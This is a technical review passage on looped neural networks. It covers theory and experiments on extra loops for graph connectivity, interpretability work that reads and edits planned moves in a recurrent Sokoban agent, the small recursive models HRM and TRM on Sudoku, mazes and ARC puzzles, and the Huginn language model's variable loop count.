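One more training loop can greatly widen the range of loop counts that work. In the same example, the upper edge is 4.5 with two training loops, 10.7 with three and 27.3 with four. The 16-vertex paths have a hardness of 5.5, so a block trained with two loops has no guaranteed loop count, one trained with three works from six to ten loops, and one trained with four works from six to 27. Each extra training loop triples the number of averaging steps, which makes δ far smaller, so lowering γ during training gains little.

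Harder training graphs have the opposite effect if K stays the same. Yang and colleagues measured this on graphs of 8,192 vertices made up of paths of equal length. The table shows the longest test paths that each block solved while also solving all shorter ones. The longest test paths had 4,096 vertices.

| Training path | Hardness (approx.) | K two below hardness | K one below | K equal to hardness | K = 5 |
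|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5 | 18 | 56 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 21 | 6 | 32 | 96 | 1,549 | 96 |
| 34 | 7 | 56 | 245 | 4,096 | 56 |
| 56 | 8 | 98 | 618 | 4,096 | 31 |
| 93 | 9 | 173 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32 |

A block trained with five loops on 13-vertex paths solved paths of 1,000 vertices, while one trained with five loops on 93-vertex paths solved paths of only 32 vertices. These figures use the test loop count that worked best for each block, chosen after testing.

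The theory also gives a loop count that depends only on the training problems. If H is the hardness of the hardest training graph, the guaranteed number of loops beyond K grows in proportion to H × 3^(K − H), and the block solves every graph whose hardness is below K plus that number. This holds in the limit of large H, for training graphs whose slowest-fading error dominates the rest. If K matches the hardness of training paths of length s, the block can solve paths of length up to almost s². If K is one loop higher, the limit is almost s⁴. These growth rates apply to long paths and do not predict the exact entries in the table.

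More training loops are useful only if training succeeds. The training signal contains the factor γ^((3^K − 1)/2), where K is the number of loops. If γ starts at 0.96, this factor is about 0.2 for four loops but less than one in a million for six. In experiments with this starting value, blocks with up to four loops reached the optimum, while those with six or eight barely changed. With a different optimiser and the larger of two computing budgets (ten times the smaller), blocks with four and six loops solved every type of path, cycle and broom-shaped graph in the test set, but blocks with eight loops still failed. Starting γ at 0.999 made eight loops work on the smaller budget, although an untrained block with that starting value already solved fairly hard graphs.

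### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes that

- attention is linear, with no softmax, residual connection or feed-forward layer, and each row is normalised,
- relabelling the vertices does not change the distribution of training graphs, which have more than one component on average,
- the starting weights are positive and symmetric in a particular way,
- training minimises the average loss over the whole distribution instead of a finite sample.

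Yang and colleagues relaxed the last assumption in the optimiser experiment by training all 32,768 weights on 256 graphs. On random graphs with 128 vertices, accuracy also rose and then fell as the loop count increased. Training with more loops widened the range of loop counts that succeeded. Some counts outside the guaranteed window also succeeded, so the formulas are conservative. All of these experiments still used the simplified attention block. The theorem also predicts the same γ from every permitted starting point, so it cannot explain why some networks trained the same way on addition extrapolated and others collapsed in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*.

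Evidence from standard transformers supports the part of the account that concerns training. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study networks with separate weights in each layer. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L edges, and no more if its weights are non-negative. They also trained a standard two-layer transformer on random 20-vertex graphs. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, even though no distance in them exceeds nine edges.

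Their explanation is that the random training graphs included distances above nine. The correct procedure cannot label those pairs, but a shortcut that treats two vertices as connected when both have many neighbours often labels them correctly. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with longer distances, the same standard transformer solved the chains. Making the training graphs too easy also hurt. A simplified one-layer network, which can span three edges, generalised poorly when trained only on distances of one or two. These experiments support matching training problems to training depth, but they involve no extra loops, so they do not test the window.

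### A second test with a gated loop

Chen tested extra loops with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. The graph network in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* moves information across one edge per loop. Chen used three methods to keep longer runs stable.

- "Silent thinking" computes the loss only from the answer after the last loop, while the number of loops varies at random during training.
- LayerScale multiplies the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts by learned factors that start at 0.0001, so the block hardly changes the state early in training. The graph network omits this.
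- A gate mixes the old state with the new one, starting at 88% old and 12% new. Over 16 loops, the direct route back to the first state then carries 0.88¹⁶, or 13%, of the training signal. An equal mix would carry 0.0015%.

Besides graphs, Chen tested nested true-or-false expressions and a text task about family relations. In the text task, where guessing is right half the time, the network reads shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob" and judges whether a stated relation between two people follows from them.

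| Task | Training problems | Loops in training | Harder problems, with enough loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 1–5 edges | 5–8 | 100% up to 8 edges, chance at 10 |
| Expressions | 1–8 levels | 4–16 | At least 90% at 14 levels |
| Family text | 2–5 relations | 1–12 | At least 66% at 6 and 7, near chance at 9 |

The graph task has a sharp threshold at one loop per graph edge. On the other tasks, where attention can reach every word from the first loop, accuracy rises gradually with more loops. For family chains of five relations, it rose from 69.8% after one loop to 81.7% after 12. On graph queries of eight to 12 edges, a Universal Transformer with learned halting averaged about 4.5 steps at the two queried nodes, which is below the threshold, and did no better than chance.

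Chen found no upper limit to the range of workable loop counts. Running 20 loops on graphs and text, or 24 on expressions, rarely reduced accuracy. The vectors that mark loop numbers beyond the training depth were untrained, but replacing them with zeros or other values changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

Chen attributes this stability to the gate, but the comparison with ungated networks only partly supports this. On graphs, average accuracy beyond the training range varied from 62% to 76% between ungated runs, but by only a fraction of a point between gated runs. On the other two tasks, networks without the gate or LayerScale scored slightly higher even at the maximum number of loops (97% against 95% on expressions and 62% against 60% on text), so the gate can't be the only thing that preserves the answer.

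Varying the loop count in training may also help, since Yang and colleagues always trained their block with the same number of loops. Alternatively, Chen's networks may also fail beyond some loop count that the tests did not reach. Those tests used at most two and a half times the largest loop count in training, whereas Yang and colleagues' three-loop example fails only after ten loops.

The failure at ten edges, which only a wider hidden state fixed, does not match either end of the range in which extra loops help. In Yang and colleagues' account, the state has an entry for every pair of vertices, so there is no equivalent limit on how much each vertex can store.

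Chen's experiment with a loss at every loop better fits what the account says about training. After one loop, networks trained this way scored 65% to 69% on 12-edge queries. Information could have crossed only one edge by then, so they must have been using a shortcut, perhaps the density of the graph. Even with enough loops, they remained near chance on ten-edge queries, while networks of the same width trained by silent thinking reached 84%. Requiring an answer after one loop has the same effect as training on graphs that are too hard, because only a shortcut can reduce the error. Silent thinking on graphs always used at least five loops, just enough for the longest training path.

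## A recurrent Sokoban player whose plans can be read

Researchers have worked out where the hidden state of a looped network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban holds the moves it will make later, and which weights put them there. Nobody has a formula that describes this hidden state at every loop, though one exists for Yang and colleagues' simpler connectivity network.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good. One early mistake can make a level unsolvable, and the right first push may depend on what has to happen dozens of moves later.

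In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built a Sokoban agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its recurrent block is a stack of three convolutional layers with gates, which control how much each layer writes into its memory. The block runs three times per move, giving an effective depth of nine layers, not counting the encoder and the small head that then chooses up, down, left or right. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so a 30-move solution takes 90 iterations. Every layer also receives the encoded board at every iteration (input injection). Each layer's hidden state has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board.

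The agent learned by trial and error. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Its design includes no model of the game's rules and no procedure for trying out moves in advance. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels, each with four boxes in an 8×8 playing area. A large feed-forward network solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in simulator of future moves solved 84%. The DRC's success rate was only 3.5% lower on levels with seven boxes than on those with four.

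Guez and colleagues also tried other ways of applying nine layers per move. A single layer repeated nine times did worse than three layers repeated three times. Nine separate layers, each run once, learned more slowly but reached a similar level. After training on harder puzzles, they did slightly better (94% against 91.5%). Sharing weights within a move was therefore not essential, although all these versions reuse their weights from one move to the next.

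### Extra iterations before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested whether more computation helps by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On medium-difficulty levels, each of which a weaker DRC had failed ten times, the agents solved about 5% more. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped state did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent, with 1.29 million parameters. Six "thinking steps", or 18 iterations, raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

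The extra thinking steps helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an obvious first push blocks a later one. On levels that the agent solved only with the six extra steps, without them it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps pushed a box to its target by a route that cut off another box. With thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for all of them. More thinking could also hurt, as in one level that the agent solved with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

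The agent sometimes gets extra iterations on its own by walking in a circle and returning to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning within the first five steps. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original course for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than a move, and waiting then replaced many of the cycles.

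These results suggest that training rewarded circling because it gives the network time to compute. However, some of the circles are probably accidents, and a test found little sign that the hidden state records whether the agent is circling.

### Reading future moves from the hidden state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict two facts about each square of the board. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. The other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.

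Each probe has only 160 weights and reads the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a single square. Probes that also read the neighbouring squares did little better, while probes that read the board instead of the hidden state did far worse. The hidden state therefore already contained the future moves, stored at the squares where they would happen, and the probes were not solving the puzzle themselves.

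Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels, each of which an earlier DRC had failed ten times. The probes' F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases found, was 86.4% for box pushes and 72.3% for the agent's own steps. The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

To observe plans forming, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, and the probes' scores rose over the 15 extra iterations. The scores measure how well the plan matches what the agent later did, so the rise shows that the plan was getting closer to those actions, which were not necessarily good ones. Evidence linking the plans to performance comes from the first 50 million training steps, in which versions of the agent with more readable plans also solved more additional levels when given time to think.

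The decoded plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often along several paths at once. If two paths led to the same target, one later switched to a different target. When a wall appeared across a planned route during play, a new route replaced the blocked one. Paths formed even on boards with no player, although some faded after many steps.

### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

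Accurate probes do not prove that these plans control the agent, because a network may contain information that it does not use. To test whether the plans do control it, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the hidden state by adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with results for random patterns in brackets.

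| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Route of a box |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| Second | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Third | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

These levels were handmade and fairly simple. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to redirect boxes at arbitrary moments and succeeded 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from pushes that would have jammed the box. When they counted an attempt as successful if any alternative direction worked without causing an obvious jam, the success rate was 82.5%. Even by this measure, the same edits to the agent's own steps succeeded only 20.7% of the time.

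When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The maze solvers with input injection recovered from disturbances in a similar way.

### How the weights build a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected the network's channels directly instead of using probes. Of the 96 channels, 32 in each layer, they found 59 that hold planned moves, which they call path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will get pushed right. If a box must go down two squares and then right two, the finished plan has "box down" active at the first two squares of the route and "box right" active at the next two.

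They then examined the kernels, another name for the filters of the convolutional layers. The path forms as follows.

1. The encoder's weights activate path channels around boxes and targets. This gives each box a possible first move and each target a possible last one.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments one square at a time. For "box right", one kernel copies activity to the next square on the right, extending a path forward from a box. Another copies it to the left, extending a path backward from a target.
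3. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which makes a turn. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.
4. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that stop a path from running into or past them.
5. The extension kernels spread negative values too. When a path hits a wall, the kernel that works in the opposite direction carries the negative value back along it and erases its last steps.
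6. Where two directions are active at the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one remains.
7. Further channels turn the box's path into a path for the agent and pick out the direction at the agent's current square, which the head reads as the next move.

After each move, the new board cancels the planned step that the agent just took. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions at different times, long-term channels store the later move. That move passes to the short-term channels once the first box has crossed.

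Taufeeque and colleagues followed the pruning step on a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and hit a second wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the choice to go straight at the junction. A path in the other direction then grew until it met the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the dead-end path remained and the plan went through the wall.

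One test of how paths compete used a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route became slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When the kernels between "box down" and "box right" were set to zero, both routes stayed active.

They also checked the classification of channels by clearing what channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute their values from the latest board. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Directly editing box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. They attribute the difference to probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

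### A fixed rule and a temporary plan

The weights contain the rule for extending a path, but they are the same for every square, iteration and level, so they cannot contain the route for a particular box. That route exists only in the hidden state, where the network builds it after the level begins and erases it step by step as the agent moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the hidden state with its average at the start of every move, the network solved no levels. The average state may also disrupt the network in other ways, so the experiment that cleared only the path channels is a better test.

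The agent's preference for short routes depends on both the weights and the evolving state. A short path tends to connect a box to a target in fewer iterations, and it then suppresses competing paths. Activity in the path channels does not measure a route's length. The kernels determine how fast paths grow, but the preference takes effect only as the paths compete. Taufeeque and colleagues used this competition to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

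A network can also hold a plan in its activations without a loop. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a feed-forward network that plays Sokoban, and their box probe reached an F1 score of 84.5%. That network builds its plan across its layers and starts over at every move, so its plans do not improve as it takes more steps. The DRC can keep an unfinished plan and continue working on it.

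### Longer paths on larger boards

The DRC's convolutional block can process a board of any size, but the head accepts only the 10×10 boards used in training (the 8×8 playing area plus its outer wall). For larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the head with small probes that read the next move from the last layer. On medium-difficulty 10×10 levels, the probes predicted the next move correctly 77.9% of the time.

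They tested the modified agent on a public collection of levels.

| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Both sides at most 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Some of the levels the agent solved had three to four times the area of the training boards. It also failed more than half of the small levels, so size was not the only difficulty. The less accurate head probably caused some of the failures. On most sets of levels, two to four thinking steps improved the agent's performance a little, and more steps didn't help further. But one large level needed 128 thinking steps, or 384 iterations.

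A simpler test used zigzag corridors, where the route is obvious but long. The agent solved them on boards up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues got past this limit by scaling up the weights in the relevant kernels. A factor of 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25, and a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. They attribute this to longer paths becoming stable. If activity normally fades along a long path, the plan stops growing before it is complete, and more iterations cannot finish it. As with the rule x → ax + 1/2 in the first section, a modest change in the weights greatly changed where the loop ended up.

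### Disagreement about search, and one family of agents

Researchers disagree about whether this process counts as search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that runs from both ends in parallel. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues uses the word only for generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. It found no values attached to competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. The 2025 study found competing paths and a mechanism that selects among them, and it calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But the selection depends largely on which path connects first, which is a weaker process than comparing the predicted results of complete plans.

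The evidence comes mainly from one type of network playing one game. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three interpretability studies. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one trained network in detail and found path channels, extension kernels and competition between paths in four others. Even in the network they studied most closely, 21 of the 96 channels have no clear role.

This agent's plans are also unusually easy to read, because its hidden state has the same layout as the board and represents a planned push at the square where it will happen. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, another game on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an environment without such a layout.

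## Small recursive models on Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

In 2025, two small looped transformers learned to solve hard Sudokus and mazes from about 1,000 examples per task, while much larger language models solved none of these puzzles. The looped networks' published scores mostly come from running them for as many loops as in training, on puzzles like those in training. The scores therefore show how much a network can gain from being trained as a loop. There is much less evidence on whether running the networks for more loops would solve harder puzzles.

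### Two states and nested loops

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million parameters. It consists of two four-layer transformers, a fast module and a slow module, each with its own hidden state. Each pass through the network's outer loop is called a segment.

1. The fast module updates its state twice, reading both states and the puzzle each time.
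2. The slow module updates its state once, reading both states.
3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat once.
4. The head reads an answer from the slow state.

Both states then pass to the next segment. A full run has 16 segments, for an effective depth of 384 layers. Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary loop tends to settle too early, so further iterations do nothing. In their design, each change in the slow state gives the fast module a new state to settle into. They compare this to brain regions that work at different speeds.

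Training uses deep supervision, which computes the error and updates the weights after every segment. Each later segment starts from the state the previous one produced, but gradients do not flow back between segments. The progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues also trained a block to improve half-finished states.

Even within a segment, training works backwards through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut, the one-step gradient, by assuming that the states have reached a fixed point, then taking the formula from equilibrium models and replacing its denominator with 1. In the earlier one-number example, this gives a derivative of 10 instead of 100, which has the right sign but is ten times too small. A learned halting rule keeps the average below two segments per Sudoku puzzle in training, but the model runs all 16 in testing.

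In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objects that HRM applies the shortcut after only four updates, when the states are unlikely to have settled. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) doesn't need to assume that they have. It keeps a current answer y and a working state z, and a single two-layer network updates both. The network updates z when it receives the puzzle along with y and z, and updates y when it receives only y and z.

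Each recursion updates z six times and y once, and each segment has three recursions. Training backpropagates through all seven updates of the last recursion. A segment has an effective depth of 42 layers, so a run of 16 segments has an effective depth of 672.

This network solved 87.4% of hard Sudoku test puzzles. When trained with the one-step gradient, it solved 56.5%, although the forward computation was the same. Using separate networks for y and z gave 82.4%. Doubling the layers and halving the number of z updates gave 79.5%, a drop that Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting. She also tried replacing the recursions with an equilibrium solver, which slowed training and made the network generalise worse.

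### Scores from 2025

Sudoku-Extreme contains puzzles on which a good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. Maze-Hard consists of 30×30 mazes whose shortest paths are longer than 110 steps. Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The table gives the scores that Jolicoeur-Martineau reports, some of which she took from Wang and colleagues.

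| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, single pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The small recursive models' ARC-AGI scores are no longer close to the best. In July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that the language model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

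The Sudoku and maze results have largely held up. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained both networks with their own code. HRM solved 50.0% of the Sudokus and 71.1% of the mazes, while TRM solved 87.4% and 80.0%.

### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden tasks in 2025, then removed or replaced its parts to see which ones mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. On the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, HRM scored about 41%.

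HRM's two-level design contributed little. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure, accuracy on the public tasks stayed within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. With a single outer loop, the two models performed equally well. HRM uses more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

The outer loop contributed much more. Training with up to two segments instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and training with up to eight doubled it.

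Most of this benefit came from training. When both were run for only one segment, a model trained with up to 16 segments beat a model trained with one by more than 15 points. Running the first model for more segments added less than that. Training with looping therefore produced weights that worked better even without looping, which fits the view that the capability lies in the parameters.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), a later analysis of TRM, similarly reports that the published network reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. Taking a majority vote over its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each task raised accuracy by 10.75 points compared with a single run.

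The ARC scores are also weak evidence that these models can learn new rules from examples at test time. When HRM solves a test grid, it receives the grid and a learned label for the task but not the task's example pairs, so it must already have trained on those examples. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the examples from the evaluation tasks alone, leaving out 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%. TRM also depends on the labels, and giving it a blank or random label reduced its accuracy to zero.

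Deep supervision may help by preventing memorisation. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes a similar network that reuses two layers in random order. Without deep supervision, the network memorised the Sudoku training puzzles and generalised poorly. This result seems to conflict with Chen's graph experiments, in which measuring the error after every loop encouraged a shortcut, possibly because a single loop of Chen's network could move information across only one edge, while a segment of HRM runs 24 layers that can each attend to the whole grid.

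### Fast and slow states without a hierarchy

Other experiments also suggest that the hierarchy is unnecessary. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of parameters. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a looped transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku.

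Jolicoeur-Martineau found that merging y and z into one state lowered TRM's Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) overcame this problem with a single state whose channels change at different rates, reading the answer only from the slow ones. Their network scored 3.8 points higher than TRM on Sudoku-Extreme and matched it on Maze-Hard. Updating parts of the network at different rates may therefore be useful even without two modules or two separate states.

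Rodrigues and Kang also studied what HRM's two states do. On Sudoku, the slow state holds the developing solution, and replacing it with the slow state from another puzzle shifts the answer towards that puzzle's answer. On mazes, the fast state holds the path. Replacing it with another maze's fast state from the fourth segment onward reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the end.

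Linear probes could read facts such as whether a Sudoku rule was broken from both of HRM's states with nearly 90% accuracy. But removing the directions that the probes used did no more damage than removing random ones, and nobody has yet found a small set of features that controls HRM's answers. By contrast, editing the Sokoban agent's state along probe directions often changed its route.

### Reasoning or guessing

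Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's error on Sudoku puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, it typically fell quickly at first, stayed flat for many segments, and then either dropped suddenly to zero or never reached it.

Some runs wandered without settling, and others settled at a false fixed point, one whose answer is wrong. One puzzle had both a correct fixed point and a false one that attracted nearby states. The network reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the correct point, but was trapped for many segments or permanently when it started closer to the false one.

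All these runs used the same weights, puzzle and available number of loops, so the starting state determined the outcome. This is clearly path dependence, which Anil and colleagues linked to poor use of extra iterations. Wang and colleagues choose HRM's initial state at random once and keep it fixed throughout training, so the network is never trained to start a puzzle from any other state.

Ren and Liu counted conflicts (repeated digits in a row, column or box) in the network's answers to see why false fixed points attract it. Answers around the false fixed point had fewer conflicts than their neighbours. The number of conflicts rose slightly on the way to the correct solution before falling to zero. HRM behaves as if it were reducing conflicts and had got stuck, but Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that it follows such a procedure.

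HRM was also unreliable on puzzles with only one row or one cell left blank, which are far easier than those in training. It solved some within two segments but then changed the solution to a wrong answer, and it failed throughout on others, even with a single blank cell. It stayed stable on only about 75% of these easy puzzles. On the hard test puzzles, it kept any solution it found.

The network therefore had not learned a general rule for leaving finished grids unchanged. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training set, which contained only very hard puzzles, and to the one-step gradient, which trains each segment to solve the whole puzzle at once. Adding a partly solved copy of every training puzzle eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

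### More attempts instead of more loops

If HRM gets stuck because of where it starts, a new attempt may help more than a longer run. Ren and Liu created nine more versions of each Sudoku by swapping digits, such as turning every 3 into a 7 and vice versa. They ran HRM on each version, translated the answers back and took a majority vote among those the halting rule had marked as finished. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%.

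Voting among ten versions of the weights saved during training gave 64.2% accuracy. Combining both kinds of voting with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%, but required many complete runs per puzzle. On mazes, a similar combination raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%. Few maze runs got stuck at false fixed points, and most failures came from instability late in the run.

Changing the puzzle's form may work better than disturbing the hidden state. Ren and Liu found that random changes to HRM's state usually disrupted the run, although they occasionally led to a solution. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows a TRM run that ended at the same wrong answer with and without a disturbance to its state. Changing the input could remove this false fixed point because the network reads the puzzle on every loop, so a different input changes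 the update rule, whereas a disturbance changes only the current state.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses more than it reasons, because most segments make no visible progress and repeated attempts help a lot. Rodrigues and Kang examined the same published Sudoku model and describe it as gradually refining a solution. When they stopped the slow state from changing after an early segment, the share of correct cells fell by 9.1 points. Stopping it later caused a smaller drop.

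These results are compatible. Rodrigues and Kang averaged over many puzzles, so their results can't show whether individual solutions develop gradually. Sudden jumps at different segments on different puzzles would also produce a smooth average. The individual runs favour Ren and Liu's account, because the hidden state also lingered near one point before jumping. But "guessing" describes the network only loosely, since it solves most of these Sudokus when given several attempts.

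### Longer runs and harder puzzles

Labovich notes that HRM and TRM were tested at their training depth and on familiar kinds of puzzles, which leaves open whether they can extrapolate. But Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 3.8 million Sudokus with a maximum of eight segments, and its accuracy continued to improve when they raised the maximum to 16 at test time. Extra segments made almost no difference on ARC-AGI.

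*Random Recursive Models* reports similar gains from running more loops without retraining. On Maze-Hard, a network trained with 16 loops overtook TRM when it ran for 24. On Sudoku-Extreme, increasing the loops per segment from 21 to 32 raised accuracy.

All of these tests used puzzles of the same kind as those in training. With extra loops, the models solved some puzzles of familiar difficulty that they had otherwise failed, perhaps because stuck runs had more time to escape. That is useful, but it is not the same as solving puzzles harder than those in training.

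Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested models on problems that differed from those in training. One task used the Game of Life, in which a fixed rule updates every cell of a grid at each step, and the network had to predict the grid after a given number of steps. The new, harder problems included predictions up to ten steps beyond those in training and unfamiliar starting patterns. Their looped model, with 13.6 million parameters, scored 66.1% on familiar problems and averaged 65.8% on the new ones. TRM scored 7.1% on both, while HRM fell from 5.0% to 0.3%.

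These figures come from runs with the loop budget used in training, so they do not measure whether running longer helps. The average also combines results on longer predictions and new patterns. In separate tests with a larger budget, extra loops helped in some domains but not others.

In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' arithmetic task, accuracy within the training range was a poor guide to accuracy outside it. The network received the numbers in an expression and its final value, and had to find the missing operators. They kept the forward computation fixed and varied only which updates they backpropagated through during training. All the test expressions used combinations of numbers that were absent from training. One version scored 99.6% when the final value lay within the training range of 0 to 101, but 17.9% when it lay between 102 and 201. Another scored 96.3% within the training range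 and 71.2% above it. They trained each version only once, but differences in the forward computation cannot explain the large gap between them.

The smaller Sudoku networks from Viakhirev and colleagues and from Labovich provide more direct evidence, because they were run longer on harder puzzles. They solved only about a third of those puzzles at best, far below TRM's 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, but TRM had trained on puzzles of that difficulty.

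## Huginn, a language model trained to run for a variable number of iterations

Huginn is a general language model whose user chooses the number of loops, whereas HRM and TRM each learn one kind of puzzle and normally run for a set number. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 800 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). It is named after a raven in Norse myth whose name means "thought".

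### Eight layers that can run as 132

Huginn predicts the next token of a text in four stages.

1. Two opening layers, the prelude, turn each token into a list e of 5,280 numbers.
2. The hidden state s(0) starts as random numbers, also 5,280 per token.
3. A four-layer recurrent block R computes s(t+1) = R(e, s(t)), and repeats this r times. A learned matrix first merges e and the state into a single list of 5,280 numbers, and the block rescales its output at the end.
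4. Two closing layers, the coda, turn the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

With r loops, the effective depth is therefore 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 20 for 4 loops and 132 for 32. The two opening and two closing layers together hold about 1.5 billion parameters, the recurrent block holds another 1.5 billion, and the table that maps tokens to vectors holds the remaining 0.5 billion.

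Input injection and the random start come from research on deep-thinking networks and equilibrium models. Geiping and colleagues adopted them to encourage path independence. In small versions of the model, adding e to the state worked as well as the learned merging, but at full size the learned merging worked better.

### Drawing the loop count at random

For each small batch of text, the training program drew a new loop count in two steps:

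τ ~ Normal(log 32 − σ²/2, σ), with σ = 1/2,

r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1.

The first step picks a typical size for the count, and the second picks a whole number near it. The mean is about 32, but the distribution has a long upper tail. By these formulas, about half of the draws are 29 or lower, about 6% exceed 64, and fewer than one in 500 exceed 128. About 1% are eight or fewer, and about one in 1,000 are four or fewer. A test with 64 loops is therefore within the range covered in training, but a test with four is practically outside it.

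Gradients flow back through only the last eight loops. In a 32-loop run, the first 24 loops do not store the intermediate results that training needs, so a long run uses no more memory for these results than a short one. The prelude still learns, because its output e enters each of the last eight loops. Bansal and colleagues likewise trained on only the last part of a longer run with their progressive loss.

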